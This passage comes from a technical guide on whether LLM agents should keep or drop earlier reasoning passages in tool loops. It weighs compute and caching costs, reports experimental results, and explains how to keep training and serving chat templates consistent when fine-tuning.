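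Suppose a passage of `r` reasoning tokens follows `H` tokens of history and leads to an answer or tool call of `a` tokens. If the passage stays, each later token has `r` more tokens to be compared with. Over `L` later tokens, this costs `βrL`. If the passage goes, the cached prompt no longer matches beyond that point, and the server has to process the answer once more. That costs `ca + β(Ha + a(a+1)/2)`. The two costs are equal when `L` reaches:

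```
L* = (a/r)(P* + H + (a+1)/2)
```

Keeping the passage is cheaper if the server will process fewer than `L*` further tokens, and dropping it is cheaper if it will process more. With Qwen3.6-27B, 20,000 tokens of history and a 2,000-token passage, the result depends almost entirely on what comes after the passage:

| What follows the reasoning | Break-even point in later tokens |
|---|---|
| 7-token answer | About 500 |
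| 50-token tool call | About 3,600 |
| 4,000-token command, such as one that writes a file | About 290,000 |

The 50-token row applies the formula to a typical short tool call. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, dropping the reasoning breaks even after about four steps. After a command that writes a long file, breaking even would take about 290 steps.

Keeping a passage of earlier reasoning can take little compute. On Qwen3.6-27B, the extra comparisons for one 2,000-token passage add about 1.6% to the compute needed to pass each later token through the weights (2,000 divided by 124,000). On Qwen3-30B-A3B, they add about 29%. Fifty such passages would add substantially more on either model.

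The formula assumes that the agent writes the same text with or without the passage, but the experiments above show that this is often false. Wisznia and colleagues used an approximate version of the formula to decide, during a run, whether to keep or drop each passage. On HotpotQA, all four models tested gave fewer correct answers with this rule than with every passage kept, and the typical run was no cheaper.

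### How the cache reverses the result

The break-even formula also assumes that the server's prefix cache includes the text the model generated. Some servers cache only the prompt, so they have to process the model's latest output again when the client sends it back, and returning a long passage of reasoning takes a lot of computation. In one worked example for Qwen3.6-27B, a 16,000-token task is followed by 2,000 tokens of reasoning and a 100-token action. The next request adds 500 tokens of input and 100 tokens of output.

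| What the server caches | Next request with reasoning kept | Next request with reasoning dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and generated text | 33.6 trillion operations | 38.6 trillion |
| Prompts only | 149.9 trillion | 38.6 trillion |

If the server caches generated text, keeping the reasoning takes slightly less compute than dropping it, because the server has to process the action again if the reasoning is dropped. If the server caches only prompts, keeping the reasoning takes almost four times as much compute on that request.

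Over a whole run, the cost also depends on how the agent behaves. Wisznia and colleagues recorded 103 pairs of Qwen3-8B runs in ScienceWorld, one of each pair with the earlier reasoning and one without, and priced the same recordings under different caches. Dropping the reasoning cost 1.74 times as much as keeping it when the server reused both prompts and generated text, 1.02 times as much when it reused only prompts, and 0.34 times as much when it reused nothing. The agent wrote more without its old reasoning, but a server without a cache has to process the entire history at every request, so the shorter prompts saved more than the extra writing added.

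A published figure for the savings from dropping reasoning therefore means little without a description of the server. Anyone who runs their own server can measure how much of the prompt it reuses from cache by sending two consecutive requests from a tool loop and checking the cached token count in the second response.

### Why a sliding window is expensive

With a cache, keeping the latest few reasoning passages and deleting older ones can be the most expensive choice. Wisznia and colleagues replayed 132 recorded runs of Qwen3.7-Plus under several deletion schedules, without changing anything the model wrote.

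| Schedule | Tokens sent | Cost with prompts and generated text cached | Cost without a cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Drop each passage immediately | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Keep the latest passage | 0.98 | 1.86 | 0.95 |
| Keep the latest five | 0.98 | 4.54 | 0.96 |
| Clear everything every five steps | 0.98 | 1.60 | 0.95 |

With a window of five, the passage from step 15 disappears after step 20. The cache matches only up to that passage, so the server has to reprocess the tool call from step 15 and everything after it. One step later, the passage from step 16 disappears and the server repeats most of the same work. Using the window sent 1.6% fewer tokens than keeping everything but cost about four and a half times as much. The cost ratio stayed between 3.97 and 4.56 over a wide range of assumptions about the model and the price of generation.

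Dropping each passage of reasoning immediately avoids a large cache rebuild because only the tool call comes after it. Clearing all old reasoning at intervals takes less computation than keeping a window of recent reasoning, because the server rebuilds the cache once every five steps instead of at every step. Old reasoning made up only about 2% of the tokens sent in these runs, so an agent that reasons more could save more by deleting it.

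The office-task result above therefore doesn't show that keeping only the latest reasoning passage is a good default, even though it was enough for those tasks. Claude Code's fault in spring 2026 amounted to keeping only the latest passage.

Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues found the same problem with prices modelled on commercial APIs. A cached input token cost a tenth as much as a new one, and an output token cost five times as much as a new input token. In 42 of their 84 tests, they kept the latest two steps intact and deleted reasoning, tool results or both from older steps. When every input token had the same price, 26 of these tests cost less than keeping the full history. With the discount for cached tokens, none cost less and 26 cost significantly more.

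The two-step delay was meant to protect the agent's work. Agents solved significantly fewer tasks in 5 of the 42 tests with the delay and in 19 without it, partly because immediate deletion removed tool results before the model had read them. Deleting tool results also made agents reread material far more often, up to 7.5 times the normal rate with the delay and 10.6 times without it. For tool results, the delay therefore reduces the harm but breaks the cache. Reasoning is safer to delete immediately, at least for this model on software repairs.

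At these prices, for people who pay per token, a cached passage of 2,000 tokens costs as much per request as 40 tokens of output. Keeping it therefore saves money if it spares the model more than 40 tokens of new reasoning at each step. With a provider that charges half price for cached input, the threshold is 200 tokens. Qwen3-8B's reasoning in the file-locking task shrank by about 4,700 characters per step, or roughly 1,200 tokens, which would easily have covered the price of keeping all its earlier reasoning.

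Cutting an old passage from the middle of a long history makes the client pay full price once, instead of a tenth, for every token after it. If 20,000 tokens follow, the extra charge equals the full price of 18,000 tokens. The cut saves the full price of 200 tokens per request, so it takes 90 requests to break even.

### Carrying a conversation into a new task

The end of a task is a natural place to cut the conversation history, but removing only the reasoning may not help. Wisznia and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B a series of unrelated ScienceWorld tasks, either in one continuous conversation or with a new conversation for each task. On the tasks after the first, it completed 17 of 96 in the continuous conversation and 30 of 96 in new conversations. With all old reasoning dropped, it completed 13 in the continuous conversation and 26 in new ones, so the earlier tasks hurt performance even without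 their reasoning.

In the continuous conversation, the model often began a new task without thinking. Its first call had no reasoning in 84 of 128 cases when the old reasoning was present and in 117 when it was absent. This never happened with a fresh start. The continuous conversation cost 40% less when it kept the reasoning, but that version completed fewer tasks.

### What to keep, what to test and when to cut

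1. Keep all reasoning in the current tool loop and return it unchanged. Dropping it can cost many correct answers on questions that need several sources, and with a good cache, keeping it is cheap. If the template or the provider's server removes some of it, leave that decision to them.

2. For earlier user turns, start with the rule the developer chose for the model. Where the client has a choice, as with GLM-4.7 or Qwen 3.6, preserve the reasoning for a coding or research job that continues over several user messages. In conversations without tools, leave it out unless a test shows a benefit.

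3. Test any departure from that rule on the agent's own tasks. Li and colleagues propose a screen of two runs for each new model version, one that keeps the reasoning and one that deletes it. Their screen covers only earlier user turns, but the same comparison works for a tool loop, provided that the finished prompts really differ. Compare success, number of steps, output tokens and the bill with cached input included. With 200 attempts in each version and a success rate near 50%, chance can move the difference by about 10 points either way; with 800, by about 5. Comparing the same tasks in both versions narrows this.

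4. Before cutting anything, have the agent record what only its reasoning contains: the current plan, the options it has ruled out and why, and any requirement it still has to meet. A file or a visible message will do. If a later tool result has changed the facts, the agent should correct the record as well, since an outdated note can be worse than none.

5. Cut rarely, and cut a lot at once. When the next task is unrelated, start a new conversation. When the context is nearly full, summarise the history while the reasoning is still in it, and continue from the summary. Avoid a sliding window on any server with a prefix cache. With recent Claude models, use Anthropic's own clearing and summarising features to avoid failing the prefix check.

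6. If the server has no cache, or caches only prompts, dropping each passage immediately may save a good deal of computation. Do this inside a tool loop only if the model accepts it and the test in step 3 found no loss worth worrying about. Work out the cost again after a change of host, and repeat the whole test after a change of model.

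## Keeping training and serving templates in agreement

Whether a model can work without its old reasoning depends partly on how its developer trained it. After learning from a large body of text, a model goes through post-training, usually in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to reproduce example conversations. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and the trainer makes rewarded responses more likely. In both stages, the model learns to respond to conversation histories in the form used during training. If those histories always contained the earlier reasoning, the model has had no practice at continuing without it.

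Likewise, a developer who fine-tunes an open model can easily train it to rely on reasoning that the server will later remove.

### How MiniMax-M2 learned interleaved thinking

MiniMax taught M2 interleaved thinking in supervised fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning. According to *The MiniMax-M2 Series*, M2's training examples alternate between thinking, actions and observations (the tool results), whereas conventional training data for reasoning models puts all the reasoning in one block. M2's examples can therefore include plans that change after a tool returns something unexpected. MiniMax generated many attempts at each task, kept the ones that scored well and cleaned them in several stages.

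For reinforcement learning, MiniMax trains on pairs of context and completion. The context is everything in the model's window at one step, and the completion is what the model generates next. Each pair is a separate training sample, although MiniMax can still calculate the reward over the whole task. If an agent framework shortens or rewrites the history before a step, the pair contains the changed history, because that is what the model received.

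This method works with any rule for handling old reasoning, so the kind of history M2 learned to work with depends on what the frameworks sent during training. MiniMax describes a history in which every step adds its reasoning, action and tool result. But it also built the system to accept frameworks that rewrite their context, so M2 may have been trained on some incomplete histories.

It is reasonable to infer that this training made M2 depend on its old reasoning. M2's benchmark losses are consistent with this, as are those of the mathematics models in *DeepTool*. In that paper, He and colleagues trained the models on one sample per step, and each sample's history included the reasoning from all previous steps. Training is also an obvious candidate to explain the losses that Li and colleagues measured, since model size didn't explain them.

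None of these studies trained one copy of a model on histories with old reasoning and another on histories without it, then tested each copy on both kinds of history. That experiment would separate the effect of training from the usefulness of the reasoning.

### The prefix property

Reinforcement learning requires a closer match between training and serving templates than supervised fine-tuning does. For each token the model generated, the trainer compares the token's probability under the model at that time with its probability under the updated model. This comparison is valid only if both probabilities are based on the same context.

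The cheapest way to supply every context is to process the whole trajectory, meaning the record of one attempt at a task, as a single sequence. This works if the prompt at each step begins with the previous prompt and the model's response to it. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Lightning v1.0*, a description of Microsoft's framework for training models inside existing agents, write this prefix property as:

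```
(p_i, a_i) ≤ p_{i+1}
```

Here `p_i` is the prompt at call `i`, `a_i` is the model's response, and `≤` means the left side is a token-for-token prefix of the right side.

A template that strips reasoning breaks the property. Let R1 be the first passage of reasoning, A1 the tool call after it and O1 the tool's result:

```
Step 1, prompt and response:         task  R1  A1
Step 2, prompt with reasoning kept:  task  R1  A1  O1
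Step 2, prompt after stripping:      task  A1  O1
```

After the template strips the first step's reasoning (R1), the second step's prompt matches the first step's record only up to the end of the task. No ordinary single sequence can represent both steps, because the model had R1 in its context when it wrote the tool call (A1) but not when it wrote its next reasoning. If the trainer uses the full sequence anyway, it evaluates the second step with reasoning the model didn't have in its context at the time. If it instead applies the stripping template to the finished message list, R1 disappears from the training data, and the model learns to make the tool call without reasoning first.

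*Multi-turn Rollout Support*, a page in the documentation for the open-source reinforcement learning library verl, gives an example of the second problem. A user asks why 2 + 2 = 4, and the model reasons, calls a search tool, reasons again and answers. QwQ-32B's template removes the first passage of reasoning. Qwen3's template keeps both passages because they come after the last user message.

Templates that strip reasoning only at a new user message preserve the prefix within a tool loop, unless the agent framework sends tool results as user messages. *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem from training a Tencent model on command-line tasks that could take 300 or more tool calls. The framework sent every observation as a user message, so the template could remove old reasoning at every step. The same setup may explain why *RTPO* (2026) describes Qwen3's template as removing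 the reasoning before each new step, while verl describes it as removing only the reasoning before the last user message.

Smaller mismatches occur even when the reasoning stays in the prompt. A model may write "having" as the tokens "h" and "aving", but the tokenizer may later split the same text into "hav" and "ing". A tool-call parser can also change the spacing in a call's arguments.

verl's *Agent Loop* reports that reapplying the template to the finished messages kept training with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, from converging even on single-turn tasks. The page gives no figures and describes the conclusion as open to investigation. Single-turn tasks have no earlier user turn to strip, so the result is evidence that changed tokens can harm training, but it doesn't measure the harm from stripping.

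### What the remedies cost

The simplest fix is a template that always keeps the reasoning. The trainer can then process each trajectory once, but the server has to keep the reasoning too, and long reasoning may fill the context window.

Another option is to split the trajectory into one sample per step, each with the prompt the model received at that step. This is correct under any retention rule, but the trainer processes the shared history repeatedly. Suppose the task and tool definitions take 1,000 tokens. At each of three steps, the model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning and a 100-token tool call or answer, and each of the two tool results takes 900 tokens. The last column extends this pattern to 30 steps.

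| How the trainer processes the trajectory | Tokens for 3 steps | Tokens for 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One sequence, reasoning kept | 9,100 | 90,100 |
| One sample per step, reasoning kept | 3,100 + 6,100 + 9,100 = 18,300 | 1,398,000 |
| One sample per step, earlier reasoning stripped | 3,100 + 4,100 + 5,100 = 12,300 | 528,000 |
| The stripped samples, merged into a tree | 9,300 | 93,000 |

In every row of the three-step example, the model learns from the same 6,300 tokens of its own output. Three separate samples with the reasoning kept take about twice as many tokens as one sequence. With 30 steps, separate samples take more than 15 times as many.

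The last row uses prefix-tree merging, which MiniMax uses to avoid the repetition. The trainer processes each shared beginning once, then branches into the separate responses. With stripped reasoning, each passage has its own branch, and only the first two tool calls need processing twice. MiniMax reports that training is up to 40 times faster and gives mathematically the same result as separate samples. The drawback is added complexity. He, Zhang and colleagues note that tree training needs special attention masks and extra work to divide the calculation between machines.

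Their own framework merges consecutive calls into one sample where the prefix property holds and starts a new sample where it fails. In their coding runs, only 36% of attempts stayed in one sample, and the average attempt produced 2.4 samples. Summaries, sub-agents and changed token boundaries can all cause splits, so these figures don't measure the effect of stripping reasoning.

Splitting can also distort the reward. Suppose a successful attempt scores 1 and is split into three samples, while a failed attempt scores 0 and stays as one. The average score, which serves as the baseline, is 1/2 over attempts but 3/4 over samples, so splitting one attempt changes the baseline for both. Agent Lightning calculates the baseline over attempts and gives each attempt equal weight in the training loss. Its best validation score was 38.2% with both changes, 33.1% with only the first, and 35.0% with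 neither. The test set had only about 400 tasks, so these differences could be due to chance.

### Training on the tokens the model sampled

The third remedy is to save the model's output as token IDs and never convert it to text and back for training. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) recommends keeping one growing list of tokens. The software decodes each response only to find and run the tool call, then converts the tool result into tokens and adds them to the list. *ProRL Agent* (2026) uses the same approach and sends token IDs directly to the model server.

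This also keeps the old reasoning, because nothing passes through a template that could strip it. But it requires the training software to control the model's input. An agent that uses an ordinary chat API sends messages, and the server turns them into tokens again at every step.

For that case, Yang and colleagues reconstruct the sequence afterwards. They fix the template so that new messages only add to the prompt, and they restore the original tokens wherever the same text has been tokenized differently. In a check of 1,402 samples, none of the tokens that the model learned from had changed. They also made the trainer use the same parts of the network that had produced each token. Together, the two fixes lowered the average gap between the log-probabilities they compared from 0.021 to 0.013. They did not measure the fixes separately, so the contribution of exact tokens is unknown.

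He, Zhang and colleagues object to restoring the original tokens if the model received different ones at the next step, because the trainer then evaluates that step under a changed prompt. The change is tiny if a single word was split into tokens differently, but restoring 2,000 tokens of reasoning that the server had removed would change the context substantially.

Using the exact tokens therefore can't repair a history whose reasoning was actually stripped. Hugging Face suggests treating everything before the last change to the history as a fixed prompt and training only on what follows. In the three-step example with stripping at every step, the model would learn from 2,100 of its 6,300 tokens. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a way to recover some of the lost training data in supervised fine-tuning. The model trains only on the final assistant message and its reasoning,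 but each conversation provides up to five samples, each ending in a different target message.

### How Fireworks, TRL and verl handle old reasoning

Fireworks lets a developer choose the rule for several models through `thinking_trace_history_mode`, whose two explicit values are `interleaved` and `preserved`. In training, `interleaved` mode makes a new sample at each user message. For the weather conversation, it would produce one sample for the three Hangzhou steps and one for the two Guangzhou steps, with the Hangzhou reasoning removed from the second. Because the second sample repeats the Hangzhou messages, training can use more tokens than the dataset contains.

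Preserved mode normally keeps a conversation in one sample. GLM-5.1 is an exception because its template can change the think tags around an earlier message when a later one arrives. The reasoning remains, but the prefix property fails, so Fireworks splits the conversation.

For DeepSeek V4, Fireworks applies DeepSeek's own rule to each training example, keeping earlier reasoning if the example declares its tools and stripping it otherwise. A dataset that contains tool calls but omits the tool definitions would therefore train V4 on histories without that reasoning, while a server that receives the definitions would keep it.

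TRL, Hugging Face's library for post-training, can test whether adding a tool result to a conversation leaves the text before it unchanged in a template's output. Hugging Face ran the test on 19 model families, and only Qwen3 failed. When a tool call has no reasoning, Qwen3's template prints an empty think block before the call, then removes the block once the tool result follows. Hugging Face's *Chat template utilities* describes a function that supplies a corrected template.

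The test conversation contains no reasoning and no second user message, so a template can pass even if it strips reasoning when the next user message arrives, as MiniMax's does.

According to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, TRL automatically replaces the templates of known model families when a developer trains only on assistant messages. Serving the trained model with the original template may reintroduce a small mismatch, such as Qwen3's disappearing think block. Saving the corrected template with the model is safer.

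By default, verl keeps the full reasoning during both rollouts and training. These two stages therefore agree, but a server that uses the model's usual template may still remove old reasoning. Setting `use_inference_chat_template` to true makes training follow that template instead. Before training an agent, verl also compares its own formatting with the template and normally stops if the message boundaries differ. If the template only drops old think blocks, verl logs a warning and continues, so a run that starts normally may still keep different reasoning from the server.

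### A check before fine-tuning

The main requirement when fine-tuning an open model is to use the same rule for retaining reasoning in training and serving. It is best to choose the serving rule first, because the agent framework and the host may limit the options. The training dataset must then contain the reasoning to be kept. As Liu and colleagues note, many multi-turn datasets omit it, and no template setting can put it back.

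On Fireworks, the value of `thinking_trace_history_mode` in training should match the value of `reasoning_history` in serving. The serving value `disabled` has no equivalent in training. Fireworks warns that leaving the training mode empty doesn't fully reproduce the documented behavior of several Qwen, Kimi and GLM models, so it should be set explicitly for those models.

Before paying for a full run, compare one finished training sample with the prompt that the server would build at the same point. On Fireworks, `render_samples_file` saves the training samples. Use a conversation with two user messages and at least two tool calls after each, and choose a step late in the second tool loop:

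```python
# history: the messages before the chosen response
# training_context: the trainer's tokens before that response
served = tokenizer.apply_chat_template(
    history,
    tools=tools,
    add_generation_prompt=True,
    return_dict=False,
    **serving_settings,   # for example, clear_thinking=False
)
print(served == training_context)
```

The tokenizer must use the same template as the server. If the training and serving token lists differ, converting both back to text will show the first difference. A difference at the end may only be the opening think tag, which some trainers count as part of the response. If a whole passage of reasoning is missing from one version, the fix is to change the serving setting or prepare the training data again before starting the run.
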